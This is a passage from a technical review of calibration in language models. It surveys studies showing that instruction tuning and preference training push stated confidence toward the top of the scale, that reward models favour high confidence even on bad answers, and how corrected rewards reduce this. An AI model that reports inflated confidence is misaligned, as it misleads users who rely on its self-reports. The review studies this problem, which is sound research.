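The problem is partly a failure of reporting. When Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence numerically on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, it wrote 100 more than 98% of the time, although it got fewer than half of the questions right. Its token probabilities still distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Across the four models without long reasoning, token probability had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numeric ratings. A small amount of training that ties confidence to the answer also helped the three models that Seo and colleagues tested, raising their AUROCs on trivia from 0.52–0.56 to 0.75–0.77 while hardly changing their accuracy.

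But models also lack information about their errors. In Gemma 4 31B, the correctness probe did no better than a combination of the model's stated confidence and token probability, so it gave no evidence of much unreported knowledge. After the same training, the AUROCs of Seo and colleagues' models on logic questions were still below 0.60, and the best that any method in their comparison reached was 0.71. Missing knowledge could even raise stated confidence, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that an uncertain model may be more easily swayed by a claim in the prompt.

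Probes can also overstate how well a model tracks its own accuracy. Researchers fit probes to labelled answers, so a probe may pick up features, such as the topic of a question, that predict errors but aren't the model's own estimate of its accuracy. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could predict from activations whether an answer was correct, even at tokens where steering had no effect on stated confidence.

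A rough calculation shows how much a model could gain by reporting everything a probe finds. Suppose that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and that a program flags the least confident answers for checking. If it flags a share $r$ of the right answers, the share of wrong answers it catches is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(r) + \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right),$$

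where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard bell curve. With $r = 20\%$, a constant confidence with random flagging catches 20% of the errors. An AUROC of 0.66, like that of the probe in Gemma 4 31B, catches about 40%, and an AUROC of 0.83, the highest that any training method reached on trivia in Seo and colleagues' comparison, catches about 69%. The remaining errors, between about 30% and 60% of the total, would still look like answers the model had good reason to trust.

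## Stated confidence before and after instruction tuning

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training data. If the tuned version states much higher confidence, neither size nor pre-training data can fully explain the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the usual summary of such comparisons, which is that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and instruction tuning worsens their calibration. But the evidence for this comes mainly from token probabilities, and stated confidence behaves differently.

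### Three models before and after

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Then they showed the model the question again with this "selected answer" and asked for the probability that it was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. The model could write only a number, so even the base models always gave one.

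Each cell shows the value before and after tuning. ECE is in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| | MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |
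| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 76.6% → 93.8% | 10.8 → 11.9 | 8.4 → 10.2 |
| | MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 36.6 → 35.4 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 24.9 → 27.6 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 49.6% → 60.4% | 35.3 → 22.8 | 6.9 → 11.3 |
| | MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 40.8 → 29.8 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 27.4% → 39.0% | 59.1 → 47.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 |

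Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons. The clearest case is Llama on ARC-Easy, where stated confidence rose by 41 points while accuracy did not change. The tuned Mistral's stated confidence averaged above 90% on every question set, although the base version's was already 84.9% on MMLU.

Qwen's stated confidence rose by only 9 to 12 points after tuning, to between 39.0% and 68.7%, so it did not reach a ceiling. With other prompts, however, Cacioli found that the same tuned model's confidence was saturated, and Miao and Ungar measured an average of 88.4% before steering. An older tuned Mistral averaged only 63.2% in Miao and Ungar's test. Whether a tuned model's confidence reaches a ceiling therefore depends partly on the prompt.

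Qwen's average stated confidence of 68.7% on MMLU also hides large errors. That average is only 3 points below the model's accuracy, but the ECE is 29.8 points, so many answers must have received far too much confidence and many others far too little.

### Better calibration from a higher number

Tuning made token probabilities worse calibrated in all nine comparisons, but it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six. Such an improvement can mean little, as Llama's result on ARC-Easy shows. The ECE fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points because the stated confidence rose and happened to land nearer to the accuracy. The base model's average stated confidence was 33.0 points below its accuracy, and the tuned model's was 8.2 points above. These gaps account for almost the whole ECE in both versions. On MMLU, where Llama was less accurate, a similar rise moved the average from 15.9 points below the accuracy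 to 23.4 points above it, and the ECE got worse.

Llama's average confidence also barely changed between question sets, before or after tuning. The base model's average stayed between 46.8% and 49.2% while its accuracy ranged over 18 points, and the tuned model's stayed between 90.4% and 91.8% while its accuracy ranged over 14. Instruction tuning may therefore explain why Llama's average confidence is high, but not why it varies so little. An AUROC for each version would help settle this, but Proskurina and colleagues report none.

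### Separating the training from the chat format

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Base models normally receive plain text, so comparing the two usually means changing the format as well as the training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) separates these changes by running each tuned model on MMLU both with and without its template. It covers a small and a large model from each of three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

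The first measurement used the token probabilities of the four answer letters. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.2 points for the base models to 19.3 for the tuned models without the template and 22.0 with it, even though accuracy also rose slightly at both steps. Tuning alone added 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 for Gemma 3 4B.

On another measure, the template can matter more than the training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked several models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 95%. Llama 3 8B gave 18 such answers as a base model, 108 after tuning without the template, and 637 with it. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the training, but in two of the three models they tested this way, the template added more of these errors than the training did.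 In their main comparison of five pairs, ECE rose by a factor of up to 15.5, partly because the tuned models were 8 to 11 points less accurate.

The researchers who tested the six pairs then asked for confidence in three ways: through the probability of the token "True", as a percentage, and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". They proposed each of the four options in turn, so a quarter of the proposed answers were right. A model that always wrote 95% would have an ECE of 70 points. The table gives the average ECE in points.

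| Way of asking | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
| Label | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 | 24.0 |

The base models' good calibration did not extend to their stated confidence. The percentages they stated had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39.3 points, whereas stating 50% for every answer would have given 25. Instruction tuning added about 16 points to the error, and the template added about 6.

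These percentages differ slightly from what a user would see, because the researchers scored the reply whose probability rose most compared with a prompt that contained no question. They did this to keep short labels from having an advantage. But the correction also removes part of any tendency to write 95 regardless of the question, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the change than for how high stated confidence gets.

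### The same answer from the model or from the user

The last two columns of the table differ in who seems to have given the answer. In one prompt, the proposed answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and in the other it was in the user's message. The answers were identical. Because the researchers used each of the four options as the proposed answer, the model would often not have chosen the one attributed to it.

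Models were more confident in answers attributed to them than in answers attributed to the user. The average difference was 15.8 points for the probability of "True", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for labels. ECE was also higher, by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. A model's confidence in the four options should total 100%, but depending on how the model was asked, the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were attributed to the assistant and between 135% and 243% when they were attributed to the user.

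Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. But the prompts also differed in other small ways. One used the phrase "your answer" after an exchange of messages, and the other used "the answer" in a single message, so attribution may not account for the whole difference.

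The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a commercial model, at 11.2 points for percentages and 22.2 for labels. It also appeared outside multiple-choice questions, when the six models judged a single answer with no options listed. The difference in percentages then averaged 10.1 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems, 8.0 on TruthfulQA and 16.5 on an open-ended version of MMLU.

This may help explain why Qwen stayed below the ceiling in Proskurina and colleagues' test. Their prompt called the answer "selected" without saying who had selected it. Attribution changed the stated percentages by 19.5 and 35.4 points in the two Qwen3 models but by only 8.1 and 1.5 in the two Llama models, so neutral wording would probably lower Qwen's numbers much more than Llama's. Nobody has tested this on Qwen2.5, the version Proskurina and colleagues used.

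The finding suggests that an application can improve calibration without retraining the model. It can let the model answer, then put both the question and the answer in a new user message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. In the six models, this brought the ECE for percentages most of the way back to the base models' level, and the ECE for labels well below it.

Much of the gain probably comes from lower numbers, which help a lot when three quarters of the proposed answers are wrong. Even after the change, the percentages had an average Brier score of 0.352, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always writing 50%. The labels averaged 0.181, about the same as always stating 25%. However, the two Qwen3 models reached 0.060 and 0.064 with labels, far better than any constant confidence could score, so in those models the remedy must have produced labels that separated right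 options from wrong ones. In the more usual case of a single answer with no options, ECE for percentages fell by 8.0 points on GSM8K, 6.3 on TruthfulQA and 14.8 on open-ended MMLU.

### What base–tuned pairs cannot show

Comparing the first and last versions of a model shows only the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and any further reinforcement learning. To find out which stage raises confidence, researchers need copies of the model saved between stages. Huang and colleagues had such copies for one Llama model, but they measured only token probability, not stated confidence.

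The other weak point is the base model's number. Cacioli had planned to include a base model in the saturation study but dropped that prediction after base Llama 3 8B gave no confidence figures in a trial. Proskurina and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only numbers, but a number produced this way may not express any judgment of the answer. Base Llama's averages were close to 50%, which is also the average of numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. Random numbers would leave a trace in the ECE, though. For a model with accuracy $a$, they would give an ECE of about

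$$\int_0^1 |a-u|\,du = \frac{a^2+(1-a)^2}{2},$$

or 27 points on MMLU, where base Llama's accuracy was 64.1%. The measured ECE was 16.6. Writing 48.2% every time would have given 15.9, so the results look more like a nearly fixed number than a random one. They would also fit numbers that varied but were too low almost throughout.

A base model's average stated confidence can also vary between experiments. Miao and Ungar report that base Llama 3.1 8B, with no steering, stated an average confidence of 48.5% on MMLU in one experiment and 18.7% in another.

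Worked examples in the prompt can also change stated confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions across 30 models and eight classification tasks, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for tuned ones, a clearer deterioration than Proskurina and colleagues found. But the base models saw two example answers with middling scores, such as 5 and 6, while the tuned models got instructions and at most one example score, a 2. Zhang and colleagues chose these scores after trying many others. In those trials, a very high example score raised the models' scores to between 8 and 10, and two identical example scores made the models' scores cluster. Some of the base models' advantage may therefore come from the examples.

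Even when the example scores in the prompt were middling, the smaller base models often gave scores concentrated around 8 or 10. Stated confidence can therefore be high and nearly constant before any instruction tuning, at least when the prompt shows the model how to report a score.

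## Preference training and rewards that favour confidence

Instruction tuning usually raises stated confidence, and researchers mostly suspect that preference training is the cause. If raters slightly prefer confident responses, a reward model trained on their choices could learn this preference. Training the language model on the reward model's scores could then amplify it until the model states near-maximum confidence in every answer.

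### What raters and listeners prefer

People often favour advisers who sound sure. In experiments that Price and Stone published in 2004, participants compared two financial advisers who estimated the probability that stocks would rise. They tended to prefer the adviser whose estimates were more extreme, even though that adviser was overconfident.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), raters of language models disliked hedging but did not favour expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues searched four sets of rated responses for phrases that hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe") and phrases that express certainty ("I'm certain it's"). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged responses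 8% less often than responses that expressed certainty, and 9% less often than plain responses, which did neither. They also preferred plain responses to those that expressed certainty.

Readers take a plain answer, one with no words of certainty or doubt, as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

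Feedback weakens this trust, but slowly. In other versions of the game, participants saw whole answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. When the system was certain only about right answers, they made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the system was certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 81% of the certain answers in those rounds, although only 66% were right. In the last 30 rounds, the system no longer made such errors, but participants still made worse decisions than normal (86% right). They recovered fully when the system had instead hedged needlessly on five right answers. A rater who never learns which answers were right has even less reason to rate confident answers lower.

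### What reward models learn

A reward model gives a score $R(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. For each pair of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in temperature scaling. The loss treats a lead in score as a probability of winning the comparison. A lead of 0.5, for example, means that raters should choose the response 62% of the time.

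Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model with answers to questions about capital cities. Its mean score was 4.03 for answers with plain openings, 0.82 for those that opened with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for those that opened with hedges. The order matches the raters' preferences, but the gaps are much larger. The difference of 2.68 between certainty and hedging means that the certain answer would be preferred in about 94% of comparisons. The gaps are larger partly because the test varied only the opening phrase, while the responses that raters compared differed in many other ways.

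When a user asks for a confidence figure, the model can no longer give a plain statement. It has to write a high number, which resembles an expression of certainty, or a lower one, which resembles a hedge. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested which of these reward models prefer. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each response. High scores were between 7 and 10, and low scores between 0 and 3. There were four conditions:

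- With no confidence scores, the reward models usually preferred the better response.
- With a low score on the better response and a high score on the worse one, they preferred the worse response much more often.
- When both responses were the same good one, they preferred the copy with the high score.
- When both responses were the same bad one, they again preferred the copy with the high score.

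The preference in the third condition is reasonable, since a good response may deserve high confidence. The fourth condition shows the bias most clearly. Every reward model Leng and colleagues tested had this bias to some degree. These included models trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models because their probabilities imply a score for every response. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not explain the confidence scale.

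### How a small premium becomes a ceiling

The last step trains the language model on these scores. In RLHF, this usually means proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that has the model write responses and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, and a number called $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

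$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Now take two responses that differ only in the confidence they state, and suppose that the one with high confidence scores $\Delta$ more. Then

$$\frac{\pi(\text{high})}{\pi(\text{low})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{high})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{low})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right).$$

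A premium $\Delta$ of 0.5 reflects only a 62% preference for the high number. If the starting model states high confidence 30% of the time, the odds are 0.43 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training with this premium multiplies those odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises them to 64 to 1. The model then states high confidence about 98% of the time.

The same multiplication hides differences between right and wrong answers. If a starting model states high confidence in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, training with the same premium raises those shares to 99.6% and 97.4%. If high and low are the only two reports, the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.51. The odds of high confidence are still six times greater for right answers than for wrong ones, so the model's probabilities keep the distinction, but a user who sees only the stated confidence loses almost all of it.

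Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, so the formula gives the direction and limit of the change but not its actual size. But the penalty can also be weaker than in the example. Leng and colleagues started with $\beta = 0.01$ for Llama 3 8B. With that value, a premium of only 0.05 would multiply the odds by 148 at the optimum.

### What happened to the stated number

Leng and colleagues first compared two existing models, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with PPO and Tulu 2 7B trained with DPO, before and after preference training. On six sets of questions, the SFT versions' confidence scores covered more of the 0–10 scale than those of the preference-trained versions, which clustered at the top.

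They then trained Llama 3 8B themselves, in two runs that separate the effects of the reward. In the standard run, none of the training prompts asked for confidence, so the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores could have little effect. The other run used the same biased reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score.

Their results do not include average confidence, but adding ECE to accuracy gives an upper limit for it. The limit equals the average if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The table shows this limit for questions answered without written reasoning, with AUROC in brackets.

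| Questions | SFT only | PPO, no confidence requests | PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.3% (0.518) | 99.4% (0.502) | 100.0% (0.500) |
| SciQ | 96.6% (0.607) | 97.9% (0.651) | 100.0% (0.505) |
| CommonsenseQA | 92.6% (0.589) | 93.7% (0.582) | 99.7% (0.511) |
| TruthfulQA | 87.3% (0.551) | 89.0% (0.544) | 98.8% (0.525) |
| Object counting | 98.8% (0.521) | 99.9% (0.499) | 100.0% (0.500) |
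| Professional exams | 91.1% (0.518) | 91.2% (0.494) | 99.6% (0.498) |

Standard PPO raised the limit by less than two points on every set. ECE fell on four of the six sets because accuracy improved. PPO with confidence requests raised the model's stated confidence almost to the top of the scale and brought AUROC close to chance. On GSM8K and object counting, the results match those of a model that always states a confidence of 10 out of 10.

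The amplification account predicts this when the reward can influence the number. The effect was much smaller in Mistral 7B, where the same kind of training raised the limit by less than three points on each set. Leng and colleagues trained that model with a stronger penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) and a learning rate one fifth as high, which may explain the difference.

### Two corrections to the reward

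If biased rewards raise stated confidence, correcting the rewards should lower it. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections that don't need questions with known answers.

PPO-M corrects the reward model. Each training pair becomes four responses: the chosen one with a high score $h$ and with a low score $l$, and the rejected one with each. Further training of the reward model then lowers

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

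which teaches it to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones.

PPO-C keeps the original reward model but removes the confidence score from the response before scoring it. It compares the resulting reward $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier rewards, and then adjusts it according to the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5).$$

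With $w = 2$, the value used in the main experiments, a response that scores 0.6 above average gains 0.6 for stating full confidence and loses 0.6 for stating none. For a response that scores 0.6 below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

PPO-M gives the best evidence that the reward causes part of the problem, because it changed only the reward model and used the same prompts as the run that raised Llama's stated confidence to the top of the scale. On CommonsenseQA, this cut ECE from 0.222 to 0.121 with almost the same accuracy. PPO-C cut it to 0.046. Both methods scored about the same as standard PPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality (8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C, against 8.00 out of 10).

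Neither correction did much to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Llama answered without written reasoning, its AUROC stayed between 0.486 and 0.612 across the six question sets. On GSM8K, where it answered only about one question in nine correctly, its ECE was still above 0.80.

One reason is that both methods learn from the quality of responses, and the better response in a pair is not always right. A further weakness of PPO-C is that its reward adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$. A model therefore does best by stating 100% when its expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below. It never gains by stating 70%, even if it has a 70% chance of being right. Rewards that score the stated confidence against whether the answer is right can avoid this.

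Applying the PPO-M idea to DPO worked better. When Mistral 7B wrote out its reasoning, this version raised AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718 on GSM8K and from 0.584 to 0.762 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached 0.595 and 0.669, so the data explain only part of the gain. Llama 3 8B improved less, reaching 0.605 and 0.704.

### Rewards for being right

Rewards that count only right answers can also cause overconfidence, even without raters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues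 examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

This argument is about whether a model answers, and it only partly applies to the confidence the model states. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model gets the same reward whether it writes 40% or 95%. Such a reward can therefore explain why training doesn't correct inflated confidence, but not how the confidence became inflated.

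Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. A target of 90% means a 9-point deduction, and the 2-point penalty in the test of five Qwen2.5 models corresponds to a target of two thirds. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related change in training, which rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Such schemes teach a model when to abstain, but not what confidence to state when it answers.

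### The effect on token probabilities

Reinforcement learning has a more direct effect on token probabilities. Suppose that one of two possible answers to a type of question is right 70% of the time, and the model gives it probability $q$. Supervised training maximizes the average log-probability of the right answer,

$$0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$. Training for reward maximizes the chance of giving the right answer, $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The first objective makes the probability match the frequency, and the second moves all of it to the better answer.

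In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this argument by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They measured confidence from token probabilities. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they used the probability of the answer label. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tasks.

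| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT clearly gave the best-calibrated token probabilities. GRPO and DPO also ended with a lower ECE than the starting model, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the trained models' higher accuracy, so the experiment does not show that either method made calibration worse. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results mainly show that SFT can repair reinforcement learning's effects. The SFT data included questions about whether an answer was correct, which trained the model directly in the judgment that some of the tests measured.

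None of this shows what happens to stated confidence, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to copy the confidence figures in its examples, whether or not they match the model's accuracy.

Token probabilities can still carry information about correctness after reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for one and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards for another. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured its most probable next tokens. Before the reinforcement-learning version started to reason, it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. The AUROC of its confidence for predicting which problems it would solve was 0.320, compared with 0.594 for the original model. Once the reasoning was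 complete, confidence helped to select correct answers. A majority vote among the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all solutions. The same filter made the SFT version less accurate.

### Which stage raises confidence

Studies that follow a model through the stages of training get different results depending on how they measure confidence. When they measure it by the model's wording, the shift towards confidence seems to come with preference training. Zhou and colleagues compared a base version of GPT-3 with one trained with SFT and one trained with RLHF. The base and SFT versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse.

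For token probabilities, the change starts earlier. Huang and colleagues followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The number of wrong answers with a token probability of at least 95% began to rise at SFT and was highest after the last stage. They suggest that SFT concentrates probability on fewer tokens and that preference training then widens the gap between the most likely token and the others. When they limited how far DPO could widen that gap in Mistral 7B, the model made up to 35.3% fewer of these errors than with ordinary DPO. However, the limit had an effect only in unusually long training, so the result is weak evidence about the amount of DPO that developers normally use.

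*Forward versus Backward* (2026) tested whether a model flags its own errors when it checks its work, which is closer to stated confidence. The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, while two versions trained with DPO flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. The trained versions were also more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to detect, which could explain part of the drop.

Leng and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence on stated confidence, and it limits how much preference training can explain. Their Llama model seems to have stated very high confidence on several sets of questions after SFT alone, before any rater's preference could affect it. Standard PPO then added little. The run with confidence requests shows that preference training can raise stated confidence further, but most of that model's high confidence was already present after SFT.

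The source of the reward models' bias is also unclear. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence scores, so raters cannot have directly taught the models to prefer a confidence score of 9 to a 2. The raters' dislike of hedging may have carried over to low scores. But developers usually build a reward model from a copy of the SFT model, so it may also have inherited a preference for high scores. To check this, researchers would need to examine the model's internals at each stage of training. Zhao and colleagues, who found the components that push stated confidence up in two tuned models, suggest comparing base, SFT and RLHF versions next.

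## What the training data teach about stating confidence

Leng and colleagues' Llama model seems to have stated very high confidence after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, so the training text may also be a cause. If writers usually follow an answer with a high number or an assured phrase, a model trained to predict their text should learn to do the same. This copying could explain why stated confidence is high, why it barely varies, or only why models prefer certain numbers, such as 95.

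### Copying someone who knows more

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argued that a model trained to imitate people will be overconfident wherever they know more than it does. Suppose that the people who write the fine-tuning examples look up every answer and then write "95%". Let $h$ be what the writer knows. For a question $x$, the model learns to produce the answer $a$ and the number $c$ with probability

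$$P(a,c \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(a,c \mid x,h).$$

The model in effect guesses what the writer knew and then writes what such a person would write. Asked about Henry Feilden, it might divide its probability among architect, politician and clergyman, sample "architect", and add "95%" because that number followed every answer in its training examples. The number reflects the writer's knowledge, so it stays the same however little the model knows.

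Gao was writing about how models act, such as how often they ask for missing information, so applying the argument to stated numbers extends it. Gao also pointed out that a model that knows more than its demonstrators should be underconfident. Gao expected reinforcement learning to reward calibration, but it does so only if the reward depends on the stated confidence.

If fine-tuning examples seldom pair a wrong or doubtful answer with a low confidence number, the argument would explain why stated confidence is high and why it varies so little. Such pairs are likely rare, since developers choose good responses as examples, but none of the studies below counted them.

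### How people write about certainty

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, a public collection of text for pre-training. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. The table gives uses per million words.

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("I know", "I'm sure", "it must be") | 280 | 104 |
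| "I know" alone | 245 | 69 |
| Hedges ("I think", "it could be", "maybe it's") | 222 | 436 |
| "I think" alone | 162 | 303 |

In answers, hedges outnumber expressions of certainty by about four to one. Expressions of certainty are more frequent in questions than in answers only because of "I know". Without that phrase, their rate is about 35 per million words in both. Many of these hedges and expressions of certainty also have little to do with confidence in a fact. In a sample of questions, people often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and in answers "I think" was often a polite way to give instructions.

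These counts don't support the simplest explanation based on training data, that models state high confidence because people do when they answer questions. But the counts leave out answers that express neither confidence nor doubt, which readers also take as confident.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto tested what GPT-3 had learned about hedges and expressions of certainty by putting them in the prompt just before the answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 got 47% right after a hedge and 40% right after an expression of certainty. After "I'm 90% sure it's", it got 57% of trivia questions right. The researchers chose these phrases, so the results do not measure the model's own stated confidence. They also did not check whether the certain statements in the training data were true. But the 57% score suggests that GPT-3 had not learned in pre-training to connect "90% sure" with being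 right 90% of the time.

Even "100%" rarely expresses full confidence. Of 100 uses that the researchers read, only three expressed complete certainty. Forty-four were negated, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

### Where favourite numbers come from

Percentages in the Pile peak at 50, 95 and 100. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto suggest that some of these numbers come from phrases such as "95% confidence interval" and "100% organic", and from computer code. The peaks fit the clustering on a few round values that Dai and Wang found in newer models. But saturated models hardly ever write 50, even though it is common in the Pile, so frequency alone cannot explain why they choose numbers near the top of the scale.

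Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, compared how often confidence values appear in several collections of text and in the responses of six commercial models. The rank correlations were weak to moderate, from 0.06 to 0.47, and those for phrases such as "probably" were 0.33 to 0.53. The researchers could not tell whether the models had trained on those collections. The value 100 is especially frequent in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who say they are completely certain, while 50 is more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

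Instruction tuning can also give a model a favourite number that it did not have before. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number between 1 and $N$ and calculated the exact probability of each reply. The study did not examine confidence, but it is a close parallel because it compares 15 models before and after tuning. Its main measure is the distance from an even spread,

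$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n)-\frac{1}{N}\right|,$$

which is 0 when all the numbers are equally likely. With $N = 30$, the highest possible value is 0.967. Tuning raised the distance in all 15 models. The distance for Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model chose 17 almost every time, although its base version had no preference for 17. Gemma 3 1B settled on 15 and Llama 3.1 8B on 14, and the base models' preferences did not predict these choices.

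Tuning can therefore turn a fairly even set of probabilities into nearly the same reply every time, though that reply differs between models. It also depends on the request. Tuned models almost never gave a multiple of 10 when asked for a random number, but they often give round numbers when asked for their confidence.

Ansari suggests that post-training data may reflect human habits of choosing numbers, but says this could not be tested because the data are not public for any of the models. The data for at least one of the models, OLMo 2 7B, are public, and other researchers have already searched them for the sources of the model's stated confidence.

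### Tracing a stated number back to training text

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) introduces TracVC, a four-step method for finding which training texts influence the confidence a model states. The paper applies it mainly to the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data.

1. The model answers a question and then, in response to a second prompt, states the probability that its answer is correct.
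2. A search engine finds the ten training texts that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer (the content texts), and the ten that share the most with the confidence prompt and the stated number (the confidence texts).
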